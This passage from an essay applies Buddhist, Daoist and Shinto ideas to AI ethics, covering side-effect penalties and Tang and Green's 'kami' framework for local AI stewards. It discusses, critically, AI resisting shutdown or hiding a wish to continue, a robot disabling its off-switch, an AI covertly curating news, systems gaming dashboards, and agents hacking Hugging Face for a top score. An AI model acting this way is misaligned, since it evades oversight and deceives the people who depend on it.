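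Utilitarians would ask almost the same question. They also count the suffering of every sentient being equally. In the eighth century, the Indian monk Śāntideva argued that if no lasting self owns a pain, people have reason to prevent pain whoever feels it. The English philosopher Derek Parfit later used a view of the self much like the Buddha's to support impartial concern. The Buddhist willingness to break rules also resembles utilitarianism. In one Mahayana scripture, a ship's captain kills a robber who is about to murder 500 passengers, partly to save the robber from the karmic results of the crime, which is reasoning that few safety researchers would want an AI to follow.

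The Buddhist and utilitarian views differ more over craving. Suppose a man tells his AI shopping assistant to buy him the latest phone, although his old one works. A system that follows preferences would buy it. A utilitarian would ask whether the phone will make him happier, and might well find that it won't for long. A Buddhist designer would also consider how the purchase affects his habit of wanting, and might have the assistant ask whether he would like to wait a week. Utilitarians can recommend the wait when it leads to more happiness, but they have no objection to a craving that someone can always satisfy easily.

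A secular version of Buddhist care also faces an old problem for utilitarians who aim only to reduce suffering. An AI could end all suffering by painlessly killing every sentient being. Traditional Buddhists reply that death doesn't end suffering, because beings who still crave are reborn. Engineers who leave out rebirth can't give that reply. They can appeal instead to the precept against killing, or to Laukkonen and colleagues' broader definition of care as concern for the flourishing of all beings, but then relieving suffering can't override everything else.

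Peter Hershock, an American philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu, worries more about machines that give people exactly what they want than about machines that disobey them. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he connects AI with karma, which he sees as a feedback loop between people's intentions and the kind of world they experience. A recommendation system learns what holds users' attention and supplies more of it. Users get better at getting what they want, but to do so they have to get better at wanting, so they can never be content for long with what they get.

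For Hershock, then, companies take and sell attention that people need to notice and change their habits. Suppose a woman watches short videos in bed until two in the morning. She agreed to the app's terms, and each video suits her taste, so neither her consent nor her revealed preferences give grounds for objecting to the app. Hershock would object that the app is wearing down her ability to turn away.

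Western critics of technology make a similar complaint, and they also want apps to stop playing videos automatically. Hershock's criticism extends to cases where the user approves of her own desires. An assistant might anticipate everything she wants, including her wish to read serious books, so that she never has to choose or wait. Someone who only wanted technology to respect her considered preferences would have little to criticise. Hershock would still expect her capacity for attention to weaken from lack of use, and might want the assistant to leave some decisions to her and let her be bored sometimes.

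### Non-self, privacy and responsibility

Ziesche summarizes the Buddhist argument about privacy as the claim that without a personal identity there is nothing to protect. This is stronger than the original argument. In *Privacy without Persons* (2022), Bryce Goodman argues that no information is private by nature, that privacy has no value in itself, and that what people should keep private depends on the norms of each setting. For example, we can see why a patient's diagnosis belongs in a conversation with her doctor but not in her employer's files without a theory of her true self.

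Hongladarom has also defended privacy on Buddhist grounds. He argues that persons exist conventionally and that people who violate others' privacy usually act from greed, hatred or delusion. He could therefore condemn the greed of a company that secretly reads a man's diary to improve its advertising, even if the man never finds out and loses nothing. A believer in rights would say the company wronged the man, while a utilitarian might find no harm apart from the risk of discovery. Hongladarom's objection would be weaker if an AI designed to act compassionately read the diary to check whether the man was suicidal. Unless it were also designed to respect privacy, such an AI might read everyone's diary.

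The *Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, bases responsibility on causal connection, which doesn't require an unchanging self. This addresses the concern that non-self also seems to threaten responsibility, because a person who commits a crime has changed by the time of arrest. In the dialogue's example, a man who steals mangoes protests that the fruit he took was not the fruit the owner had planted. The monk Nāgasena and the king agree that he still deserves punishment, because the mangoes he took grew from the ones the owner planted.

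The reasoning applies well to software. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice in March and its developer replaces the model in April. The developer can't escape blame by pointing out that the March model is gone, because the same company trained it, sold it and profited from it. Yet Buddhists also trace every event to many conditions, which here include the training data, the hospital that bought the chatbot and the patient who trusted it. A company's lawyer could use this idea to spread the blame until nobody was held liable. Courts would still need to decide which contributors could have prevented the harm, because the teaching of non-self doesn't determine that.

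Non-self appeals to safety researchers because a machine without a self to protect might not resist being shut down. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes an AI with no drive to preserve itself, and notes the resemblance to the Buddhist idea of letting go of attachment to one's own existence. It also raises the question of whether a model that talks calmly about being shut down is indifferent or has only learned to hide a preference for continuing.

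Indifference to its own survival would not be enough to make a machine accept being switched off. As Russell points out, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Boundless care could strengthen this kind of reason. A bodhisattva vows to remain in the world for as long as any being suffers, so a machine that took the vow seriously would have a strong reason to stay on. It would also need enough humility about its own usefulness to accept that people might be right to stop it. The idea of emptiness could provide that humility, but only if the machine applied it to the vow itself.

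Buddhists disagree about whether a machine could have such insight. According to *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions*, Paul Andrew Powell argued in 2005 that even a sentient machine would not reach enlightenment, because it would have to see its own self and consciousness as illusions, and collecting more data might make this harder. Laukkonen and colleagues set the question aside. They think a machine could act as an enlightened being would without experiencing enlightenment.

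### Whose Buddhism

Most of the technical work comes from Western universities. Laukkonen and his seven co-authors were mainly at institutions in Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The follow-up came from Oxford, and one of its three authors was also at Google DeepMind. Doctor's group was more mixed and included a Buddhist studies institute in Nepal and a laboratory in Kyoto. Hongladarom is based in Bangkok, so his work is more independent of Western institutions, though it is not East Asian.

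The sources are also largely Indian and Tibetan. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on Nāgārjuna, Śāntideva and the Pali scriptures, along with recent Tibetan teachers. They draw less on East Asian Buddhism, mainly using the *Diamond Sutra*, a text of Indian origin that became central to Zen, and a remark by the Japanese Zen teacher Shunryū Suzuki. They acknowledge that they build on research into modern forms of Buddhist practice, many of them already adapted for Western clinics.

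The Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori had brought Buddhism and robotics together half a century earlier in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974). Mori, who also described the "uncanny valley" of robots that look almost human, argued that robots have buddha-nature, much as Zhanran had argued of grass and stones. His argument is about how engineers should regard the machine, while Laukkonen and colleagues propose changing how the machine regards everything else.

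Buddhist teachers have begun to comment on the newer work. Scammell's *Emptiness and Emerging AI* describes a 2025 symposium in London attended by about thirty researchers, teachers and practitioners. Its organisers, including Laukkonen's co-author Fionn Inglis, practise in the Nyingma school of Tibetan Buddhism. Several teachers were curious but doubted that anyone could turn emptiness into an algorithm, because the teaching holds that no concept captures reality, and an algorithm needs exact definitions. Inglis wants to build a benchmark for wisdom, and the group discussed asking Buddhist teachers to help judge the answers. People trained in the tradition could then correct the engineers' version of it with an authority that GPT-4o, the grader in the first test, lacked.

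## Daoist non-forcing and limits on intervention

The *Daodejing*, also called the *Laozi*, opens with the claim that a way people can put into words is not the constant way, a doubt much like that of the Buddhist teachers in London. Yet its ideal of *wu wei*, acting without forcing, looks easier to engineer than emptiness. AI safety researchers already worry about systems that push too hard towards a goal, and have a formula for making them push less.

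The *Laozi* recommends *wu wei*, or non-forcing, mostly to rulers. In chapter 57, a sage observes that prohibitions make people poorer and conspicuous laws produce more robbers, but that people change by themselves when he stops forcing them. *Ziran and Continuous Orderly Transformation* (2025), an article from Peking University, argues that *ziran*, the quality of being "self-so", belongs to the common people and to all things, and depends on a ruler who practises *wu wei*. If an AI has some of a ruler's power, one measure of how well it is doing is how much people still manage for themselves.

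Suppose an AI runs a block of flats whose residents have worked out a rota for the washing machines. A nurse on night shifts gets the best hours, and one old man does his washing whenever he likes. An AI told to make the best use of the machines would write a new timetable. One designed around *wu wei* (non-forcing) would get a broken dryer repaired and leave the rota alone. A follower of the economist Friedrich Hayek would also leave it alone, because Hayek argued that planners lack the scattered knowledge behind such arrangements. The Daoist and the Hayekian might disagree if the residents began selling their slots. Hayek favoured markets, but chapter 3 of the *Laozi* advises rulers not to prize rare goods, because prizing them turns people into thieves.

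As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the *Laozi* contrasts *wu wei* with action that comes from self-serving desire. The term doesn't mean doing nothing, and the *Laozi* doesn't rule out all war. A sage without restless desires would drink little, while someone who makes a rule to drink less is still striving.

The *Zhuangzi* contains the best-known example of non-forcing action. In *Selection from the Zhuangzi*, Cook Ding carves an ox for Lord Wenhui as smoothly as if dancing. He explains that a mediocre cook needs a new knife every month because he hacks, while a good cook needs one every year because he cuts. Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years and carved thousands of oxen with it, because he guides it through the spaces between the joints. At a difficult place he slows down, watches what he is doing and barely moves the blade until the meat falls apart.

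Ding's method keeps his knife from wearing down, but he is still butchering an ox. Moeller (2022), in *El Carnicero del Rey*, reads the story as a satire on the rituals and politics of ancient China and the violence they concealed. Even on the usual reading, in which Ding's skill lies in fitting his action to the ox, the action is drastic and irreversible.

### The gardener and Hundun

In *Heaven and Earth*, another chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, Confucius's disciple Zigong meets an old gardener who climbs down into a well with a jar, carries it back up and pours the water over his vegetables. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a wooden lever that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener already knows about it and would be ashamed to use it. His teacher taught him that people who have ingenious machines come to do things in a machine-like way, and that this gives them a *ji xin*.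 In the version on the Chinese Text Project, James Legge translates the term as "scheming mind", while *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* uses the more literal "machine heart".

The gardener fears what a device does to its user even when it works perfectly. A teacher might use an AI that scores essays on structure, vocabulary and evidence, and find after a year that she no longer notices whether an essay is funny. People can reach the same worry without Daoism. *The message hidden within the pattern*, published in 2026, uses the philosopher C. T. Nguyen's idea of value capture to describe a "reverse alignment problem", in which people simplify their own values until machines can satisfy them.

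The story does not simply recommend refusing machines, either, because when Zigong gets home, Confucius tells him that the gardener only pretends to practise the arts of Hundun, looking after what is inside him and neglecting what is outside. Someone who had really mastered them could live an ordinary life and keep his simplicity. Song's view is closer to the gardener's. Song argues that AI is not a natural development, and that respect for natural ways of life should guide AI and sometimes suppress it. But it is hard to say which ways of life are natural. The *Laozi* treats families and kings as part of the natural order, and the gardener's well is hardly more natural than the well-sweep he refuses.

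Hundun appears in the Chinese Text Project's *The Normal Course for Rulers and Kings*. He rules the centre of the world and has no openings in his body. The rulers of the southern and northern oceans, whose names *Zhuangzi's Death of Hundun* (2021) translates as "Fast" and "Quick", often meet in his land, and he treats them very well. To repay him, they decide to give him the seven openings that everyone else has for seeing, hearing, eating and breathing. They drill one a day, and on the seventh day he dies.

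The story of Hundun is a warning about helpers who assume everyone should be like them. Confucius's rule against imposing on others what you wouldn't want yourself wouldn't have stopped Fast and Quick, because they were happy to have eyes and ears. A daily safety check wouldn't have helped much either, because Hundun was still alive after six holes. An AI companion could make the same mistake with a quiet man who lives alone, signing him up for club after club because most people are happier with company. Even if each club did him good, all of them together could destroy a life that suited him.

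John Stuart Mill would also have told Fast and Quick to leave Hundun alone, because he thought a person's own good never justifies forcing him. But if Hundun had asked for the holes, Mill would have had no reason to forbid them. A Daoist could still object that all three were ruining something by trying to improve it.

### A penalty for side effects

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) suggest applying *wu wei* to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In one sentence of *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, they ask when systems should prefer minimal interventions "in the Daoist spirit of *Wu-Wei*", with rewards for low-impact, reversible actions that still achieve the goal. They also list low-impact penalties among the tools that other traditions might supply, but they give no formula and run no experiment.

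A suitable formula was already available. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, began from the fact that designers forget things. A factory robot that earns its reward only by making widgets has no reason to avoid spilling paint or breaking a machine. But a broken machine gets in the way of many goals, probably including the ones its designers forgot to mention. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise a robot for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. In the version used by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, an action's score is

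R(s,a) − (λ/N) Σ|Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

where s is the situation, a is the action, R is the reward for the task and ∅ is doing nothing. Each Qᵢ measures how well the robot could go on to pursue some other goal, and N is the number of those goals. The designer chooses λ, which sets how heavily side effects count.

Suppose a workshop robot has to clear a blocked conveyor belt, with λ = 1 and two other goals. On another day, it finds a worker trapped in a press.

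| Action | Reward | Change in the two abilities | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the belt open | 10 | 6 and 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unload the belt piece by piece | 9 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Smash the press to free the worker | 10 | 12 and 12 | 12 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the belt open earns slightly more reward, but the gentler plan scores higher overall, 8 to 5, which is the kind of result Ghasemi and Crowley want. However, the rescue scores lower than doing nothing.

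The other goals don't have to be sensible. In 2019, Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough in one test, which suggests that damage tends to interfere with almost any goal. They count gains in ability as well as losses because a robot that hides to avoid being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. A simple version of their robot still disabled its off-switch because it compared actions only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

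Turner and colleagues then tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game where an agent moves around a grid of living and dead cells and can disturb nearby patterns just by approaching them. In one task, the agent earned reward for making grey cells in certain places while new yellow cells appeared at random, and it had no instruction to spare green cells. With the penalty, it earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of the side effects. In a task of removing red cells, the penalty reduced side effects by only a quarter. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

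Turner and colleagues built on earlier attempts by Western AI researchers to limit a machine's impact or keep it from closing off future options, and none of this work came from Daoism. Engineers had been testing such penalties for years when Ghasemi and Crowley connected *wu wei* with low impact. A robot with such a penalty behaves the same way whether or not its designer drew on Daoism, so their suggestion is not a distinct approach.

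The formula also gives strange results for the two Zhuangzi stories about cutting. If one of the other goals were ploughing, Cook Ding would receive a heavy penalty for carving the ox, however well he followed the joints. Fast and Quick might receive almost no penalty for killing Hundun. As *Be Considerate* (2021) points out, the penalty tracks changes in the agent's own abilities, and Hundun's death would leave his friends as able to rule their oceans as before.

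*Be Considerate* also describes a proposal to reward a machine for a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much influence the person has over what happens next. This reward could make matters worse, because giving Hundun eyes and ears would look like a large increase in his influence. A penalty for any change in his abilities, up or down, would have protected him, but it would also discourage a surgeon from restoring a blind woman's sight.

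### Rescues and emergencies

The robot in the table leaves the worker in the press because the formula measures every change against doing nothing, so doing nothing has a penalty of zero even when someone is dying. If a designer lowered λ to anywhere between 0.25 and about 0.83, the robot would unload the belt gently and also free the worker. But a rescue that changed each ability by 50 would need a λ below 0.2, and the robot would then cut belts open again. The designer could instead set the reward for saving a life at 1,000, but that only works for emergencies the designer has thought of, and the penalty was meant to cover what designers overlook. Engineers still use penalties of this kind. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts λ as the system runs, because too much caution "paralyzes the agent".

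*Wu wei* does not require such paralysis. According to chapter 27 of the *Laozi*, the sage is good at saving people and abandons nobody. The *Zhuangzi* compares the mind of the perfect man to a mirror, which responds to whatever is in front of it and keeps nothing. A trapped worker calls for an immediate response, so a Daoist could smash the press. He would be more suspicious of a robot that then took over the whole workshop to prevent every future accident.

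*Wu wei* gives little guidance about which response is right. Suppose an AI controls a dam and the forecast is for a week of heavy rain. Chapters 63 and 64 of the *Laozi* advise people to deal with difficulties while they are still easy, so the AI should release some water on Monday, even though this floods a meadow. Any competent engineer would agree. If nobody acts until Thursday, the AI may have to choose between flooding a village and flooding the farmland that feeds it. A utilitarian would compare the harm, and a follower of Scanlon would ask which choice the people affected could reasonably reject. A Daoist could say that a skilled operator will see what the situation requires. Cook Ding could see where to cut because he had carved thousands of oxen, all with joints in the same places. The AI could practise on thousands of simulated floods, but somebody would still have to tell it whether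 to spare the village or the farmland.

### D'Ambrosio on prediction and control

In *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, D'Ambrosio (2025) translates *wu wei* as "not acting-for". A robot that tries to keep its impact score low would trouble him because it is still trying to achieve something. But he objects more to the hope that people can use AI to predict and control the world than to any particular machine.

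He first argues that an algorithm's predictions help make themselves true. When Netflix recommends a film, it predicts that you will watch the film if you are shown it, and you might never have found it otherwise. Police software can work the same way. The sociologist Sarah Brayne found that officers look for crime in the areas a program marks as risky and find it there, and their reports then become data for the next prediction.

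D'Ambrosio's second argument starts from chapter 2 of the *Laozi*, where people who call some things beautiful make other things ugly. He thinks every ethical theory similarly fixes in advance what counts. A strict follower of duty, for instance, knows before hearing about a case that its consequences won't matter. An algorithm also fixes what counts in advance, because engineers must turn any value they give it into something it can calculate. He concludes that "AI itself is an ethic", whatever moral theory its makers add.

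D'Ambrosio's example comes from the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter a sweet each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She soon realised she could earn more by making him drink more water. The writer Brian Christian suggested that Gans take away an equal reward each time she did so, to cancel the gain. In D'Ambrosio's view, this repairs one mechanism with another, even though Gans wanted his daughter to be kind to her brother.

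The argument works best against systems that reduce people to a score. It is weaker against AI in general, since a language model made of numbers can still discuss a broken promise from several points of view and leave the matter open. Similarly, people think with electrical and chemical signals, but that doesn't make their moral views electrical or chemical.

D'Ambrosio's most practical advice is to ask whether people need an algorithm at all before trying to make it fair. A court that followed this advice might stop giving judges computer-generated suggestions for sentences. But Brayne and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, on whom D'Ambrosio relies, criticise such systems without using Daoism. D'Ambrosio would also have Russell's machine remain uncertain, which is close to what Laukkonen and colleagues derive from emptiness. He would have the machine enhance people's preferences rather than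 maximise their satisfaction, but he doesn't explain how it would distinguish an enhanced preference from one it had merely changed. He admits that a new attitude "does not necessarily solve many serious problems".

### Government that nobody notices

D'Ambrosio reads the *Laozi* as a lesson in humility but acknowledges that one can also read it as a book of strategy. Han Fei, a third-century BCE philosopher who favoured strict laws and strong rulers, used it that way. In chapter 3, the sage governs by emptying people's minds and filling their bellies. Chapter 65 recommends keeping the people ignorant. Sympathetic readers take this to mean freeing them from cunning and artificial desires, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the author may have meant it literally, as advice on controlling the people.

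An AI could follow this advice very effectively. Suppose a town's main employer plans to close its factory, and the AI that selects local news shows people fewer stories about the closure and more about football. The AI bans nothing and threatens nobody. Residents stay calm and believe they simply lost interest. The *Zhuangzi* praises kings whose work benefits everyone although nobody can name them as its source, and this AI would fit that description.

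Daoists could answer that the company behind the AI is acting out of greed, so the AI's influence isn't *wu wei*. But residents can't see the company's motives, and they can't deliberate about an influence they haven't noticed. Safety researchers want a powerful system to leave records that people can check. A machine designed to leave no trace would be harder to correct than one that gave open orders, so the Daoist ideal conflicts with ordinary safety practice. Designers could avoid this conflict by having the AI interfere as little as possible and announce whatever it does, but they would have to give up part of the ideal.

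### Yuk Hui's cosmotechnics

D'Ambrosio wants people to change their attitude to technology, while Yuk Hui thinks technology itself could take different forms. *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (Hui, 2016) defines cosmotechnics as the union of the moral order and the cosmic order through technical activity. On this view, every technology belongs to a particular cosmology.

In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, by Hui and Gardels, Hui describes a unity in Chinese thought between *dao*, the way, and *qi*, meaning a tool (a different word from the *qi* that means energy). Cook Ding's knife illustrates this unity, because it stays sharp only if its user follows the structure of the ox. Hui's own example is medicine. He says that Western doctors treat the body as a mechanism, whereas traditional Chinese doctors try to restore its harmony and describe it in the terms they use for the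 cosmos, such as yin and yang. In his view, China's modernisers forgot the connection between *dao* and *qi* when they adopted the Western idea of technology as a means of mastering nature.

The medical example also shows a limit to the claim. In the 1970s, the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou found a way to extract the malaria drug artemisinin after reading a remedy by Ge Hong, a fourth-century Daoist. The drug also works for patients who know nothing about yin and yang. Hui could reply that a society's view of the world still affects which illnesses its doctors study and what they count as health. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than that a technology always belongs to one cosmology.

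In *Art and Cosmotechnics*, Hui continues his earlier argument for technodiversity, the development of many technologies from different cultural traditions. He opposes the single technological future that he associates with Ray Kurzweil and other believers in a "singularity". His concern differs from AI alignment. An engineer who made a chatbot do exactly what its users intended would have solved the alignment problem for that chatbot, but Hui would still ask why every country should have the same kind of chatbot. But his concepts are only partly independent of the West. His book takes its title and starting point from Martin Heidegger's 1954 essay on technology, though he criticises Heidegger for looking for a new beginning only in Greece.

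A Daoist AI may not be possible on Hui's account. In a conversation published by e-flux, he says that an AI's poem always has a calculable end, because the logic of such machines is to pursue a goal. If he is right, no system trained to maximise a score could act without "acting-for", and adding a penalty would only give it a more complicated score to maximise.

Technodiversity would limit the damage from a hidden fault in any one model, which could harm patients in every country at once if hospitals everywhere relied on it. But governments would have more systems to test, and they would find it harder to agree on common rules for builders who disagreed about what the machines were for. The risk would be small if each system served a single town or forest, and much greater if every major power built its own superintelligence.

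## Shinto and AI as a local guardian

Audrey Tang and Caroline Green want to build AI systems that each look after one town, river or community. They call such a system a *kami*, after the spirits of Shinto. Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister, and Green studies social care. They developed the proposal at the University of Oxford.

The best-known definition of a kami comes from Motoori Norinaga, a scholar who wanted to strip Chinese ideas from Shinto. He applied the word to anything out of the ordinary that inspires awe, whether a god in the old chronicles, a mountain, a tree, a fox or a human being. Kami need not be kind. Sugawara no Michizane, a court official, died in exile in 903. When lightning later struck the palace, people blamed his angry ghost. The court honoured him as a kami to calm him, and students now pray to him before exams.

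Japanese people also hold rites for tools. At the yearly *hari-kuyō*, people who sew take their broken needles to a shrine or temple and push them into soft tofu to thank them for their work. In *Virtuous AI Can Free the Future*, Tang writes that kami live in mountains, rivers and everyday tools, and that recognising them means accepting that everything around us has a spirit that demands respect and care.

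Taken literally, this gives a needle interests of its own, which is hard to believe. But people who thank a needle may learn to use things carefully, and that benefit doesn't depend on spirits. Kim and Strudler defend the respectful treatment of robots on similar grounds. The case for places is stronger. A villager might say that draining a spring destroys something valuable even if every household gets better water from a pipe. A calculation of what the households gain would leave out that loss. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold, who valued the integrity of the land itself, would have agreed with the villager.

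It is less clear whether Tang thinks an AI deserves respect. The same essay describes AI systems as new neighbours, but *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025) presents the kami as a metaphor for a local steward that people can switch off "with no regret" once its community no longer needs it. The two descriptions seem to conflict, because a neighbour's place in a community doesn't usually depend on being needed. The needle ceremony suggests one way to reconcile them, since people can thank a tool and still retire it. Thanking an AI before retiring it would be enough only if the AI could not suffer.

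### The 6-Pack of Care

Tang and Green's main worry is the imbalance of power between people and machines that work thousands of times faster. A social media algorithm designed to hold people's attention shows them whatever keeps them arguing, which damages their relationships. Tang compares people to a garden and says a good gardener works at the garden's speed. The aim is "relational health", by which they mean the condition of the relationships within a community, including those with AI systems.

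Their framework, the 6-Pack of Care, has six design principles: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. The project's website, Civic AI, illustrates them with a chatbot that helps people claim emergency money after a flood.

Attentiveness means finding out what the people closest to a problem need before optimising anything. Responsibility means turning those needs into promises that someone has to keep. The flood chatbot's operators, for example, promise to decide urgent claims within 48 hours. Competence means checking that the system works. Each refusal comes with a record of the rule and sources behind it, and in Civic AI the chatbot passes a claim to a human caseworker if it can't read a document. Responsiveness means giving the people affected a way to contest the result and have it corrected.

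These four principles form a loop. In Civic AI's example, the chatbot refuses 31% of claims within a day in a district where many people work night shifts. One claimant, Elena, has no paper lease. The contract calls for a pause when refusals in a district rise above 25%, so an oversight board stops the system, withdraws the rule that caused the refusals and has the operators compensate those affected. Bilingual reviewers then correct the rules and add a test to catch the same mistake. The operators have learned that they overlooked people without leases, which brings them back to attentiveness.

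Solidarity extends the loop to many organisations. Tang argues that a provider has little reason to listen to people who can't leave, so people need to be able to take their data and contacts elsewhere, much as they can keep a phone number when they change networks. Symbiosis keeps each system local and temporary. Without that limit, an attentive and competent system could become so useful that nobody dared to replace it.

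### Limits, measures and retirement

People set a kami's limits. Its operators publish an engagement contract, ideally one page long, that states its purpose, what it must not do, what data it uses, when it has to stop and who is accountable. An assembly of the people affected can recommend terms, and the operators must either adopt them or publicly explain why they haven't. An independent board of community members, lawyers and subject experts can pause the system or veto major changes, and a large enough group of affected people can also trigger a pause.

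The contract caps the system's computing power, its reach and how long it keeps data. Civic AI proposes that outside infrastructure enforce these caps, because a system that reported on its own compliance could hide a breach. A kami may not widen its scope without new authority and local consent.

Each principle has one main public measure.

| Principle | Measure | What people check |
|---|---|---|
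| Attentiveness | Representation gap | Which affected groups are still missing from the record |
| Responsibility | Promise fidelity | What share of promises have an owner and are on schedule |
| Competence | Verified execution rate | What share of audited decisions stay within the rules |
| Responsiveness | Trust-under-loss | Whether people trust the system more after it has harmed them and tried to repair the harm |
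| Solidarity | Bridge index | Whether groups that usually disagree take part and endorse decisions together |
| Symbiosis | Exit readiness | Whether the system could stop on schedule without harming anyone's rights or interrupting the service |

According to Civic AI, each community chooses a good-enough level and stops there, because people who chase a score start to game it. This rule is unusual in a field that mostly tries to maximise scores. Trust-under-loss still looks easy to game, because a well-written apology may raise trust without preventing another mistake. The framework therefore also tracks whether the same harm recurs within 90 days.

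The flood chatbot runs for six weeks. Its maps, tests and institutional records then go to the city's housing office, and its operators check that the service will continue before they switch the chatbot off. Private conversations are not transferred, and other personal data expire after 90 days unless people agree to pass them on. For longer-lived systems, operators rehearse the handover twice a year. These steps follow from the principle that someone must still pay the remaining claims after the software is shut down.

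Tang (2026) describes a small working example, a model called jdd-kami that ran on a computer on a tray table during a flight. Tang and a collaborator, Tenzin Yangtso, had supplied the model with their own writing and arguments. It had no internet connection, and its makers could inspect the hardware and shut it down. This shows that a local model can run without a company's servers, but jdd-kami was a writing assistant for two people, so it doesn't test how assemblies, oversight boards or handovers would work.

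Tang and Green also want a kami to have no drive to expand or survive. Civic AI says that such an agent treats its own shutdown as success. But a system devoted to a river would have the same reason to stay on as Russell's coffee-fetching robot. Tang and Green acknowledge that a system can seek power even while staying within its limits. They propose outside audits and checks on its growing abilities, which any AI safety researcher might recommend. *Inside the Kami*, an essay on the project's site, suggests reducing the danger at its source. It borrows the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's idea of a core that predicts what is true but has no goals, and it leaves people to authorise any action.

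### A water board and its neighbour

A town's water board uses an AI assistant to predict demand, find leaks and plan repairs, and the assistant has cut losses by a fifth. The next town downstream loses a third of its water and asks the board to let the assistant run its pipes as well.

A software company would probably sign the second contract at once, but under Tang and Green's rules the board would need new authority from its own residents and the consent of the neighbouring town, which would also need some say over the system's limits. It would be simpler to give the neighbours the software, tests and repair methods so they could set up their own assistant under their own contract. The two boards could then sign a treaty to share warnings. If sewage entered the downstream supply before any of this was ready, the town could ask for help from a regional system, whose operators would have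 to record why they had stepped in and for how long.

Suppose merging the two systems would save another 5% of the water. A utilitarian would merge them unless the risks outweighed the saving. Tang and Green would more readily accept the waste to keep both systems easy to replace. Their framework therefore differs from simply optimising the water supply. It differs much less from the work of Elinor Ostrom, the American political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation. Tang and Green use her idea of overlapping local authorities.

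Shinto doesn't clearly favour two assistants. Both towns drink from one river, so the river's kami would watch over both. Priests can also divide a kami's spirit and install it in a new shrine without weakening the original, and popular kami such as Inari and Hachiman have thousands of shrines across Japan. On that model, the water board could copy its assistant into every town that asked. The rule against expansion comes from a fear of powerful AI, and Tang and Green have chosen the parts of Shinto that fit the rule.

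### Quarrelling guardians and local majorities

In a dry August, the upstream assistant has to keep its reservoir above a safe level, while the downstream assistant has to supply a hospital. Each is faithful to its own town, and there isn't enough water for both.

To prevent such fights, Civic AI proposes that the systems' operators agree on shared rules in advance, as countries do for trade, and send a problem to a higher level only when the local level can't solve it. But countries break trade agreements, and an upstream town with a full reservoir has little reason to accept shared rules. A regional system that rationed the river every August would also become the permanent centre of power that the principle of symbiosis is meant to prevent. The project admits that it has not settled who draws the boundaries of "local" or who may escalate a dispute, which are the decisions that matter most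 for the two towns.

Conflict can also arise within a town. Suppose most residents want the assistant to cut off households that pay late, and nearly all of these are migrant families on one estate. Tang and Green include several protections against this. Some rights cannot be put to a vote, and a proposal should win support from groups that usually disagree, as well as from a majority. People can also take their data and leave.

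Being free to leave doesn't help the families, because they can't take the water pipes with them. Requiring support across groups may stop the cut-offs, but it could equally block a proposal to forgive the families' debts if the other residents refused to endorse it. Most of the families' protection comes from the fixed rights, which Civic AI openly attributes to the liberal political tradition. Someone who trusted only in the goodness of local communities would have no way to help them.

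### Competition from systems without limits

A harder objection, which Tang and plex discussed in a published conversation, is that bounded systems will lose to unbounded ones. Plex, who has worked on AI safety for a decade, argued that a more capable agent sees further ahead and can steer towards situations that give it even more influence. Companies would earn more from systems with fewer limits, and each small step towards giving machines more control would look reasonable. People could lose their influence within a few years even if no single system seized power.

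Tang compared unbounded AI to Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. When countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out such chemicals, good substitutes were not yet widely available, and the deadline pushed companies to develop them. Plex replied that replacing Freon cost little, and that nobody had held back a technology as valuable as AI. Tang then suggested public dashboards showing, for instance, how polarised a community was becoming, so that people could see when AI was harming them. Plex thought this would help for a while, but that a strong enough system would learn to make the dashboards look good while people's lives got worse.

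They also disagreed about moral philosophy. Plex thought that people would eventually need a general theory of what is good to keep powerful systems safe. Tang said that moral questions are fairly easy to solve at a very local scale and that the answers can be combined level by level. The dry August is a problem for that view, because each town can know exactly what is good for it and the conflict begins only when somebody combines the two answers.

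On the project's site, Civic AI responds to the economic argument by proposing policies that would change what is profitable. Laws can require companies to let users move to rivals, and governments can refuse to buy systems that nobody can audit. Civic AI claims only "partial protection" against an unbounded superintelligence. Thousands of locally owned systems would at least have no single point that an attacker could capture. This argument is close to Hui's case for technodiversity. But if most towns built their assistants on the same few free models, one hidden fault could affect them all.

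The way engineers train a kami could also weaken its limits. In a talk in Tokyo in July 2026, Tang contrasted Japan's proverbial eight million kami with a single all-powerful machine. Tang also blamed AI agents' hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, on training that rewards high scores. In Tang's account, the agents broke in because the platform might have held the answers they needed for a top score. Yet Civic AI proposes training agents to optimise for endorsement across different groups. This endorsement is also a score, and a kami trained on it might learn to please every group without helping any of them.

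Shinto's history suggests that local guardians need political protection. From 1906 the Japanese government merged village shrines to bring them under tighter control, closing tens of thousands. The naturalist Minakata Kumagusu campaigned against the mergers, partly because villagers were felling the sacred groves of the closed shrines.

### Care ethics and Oxford

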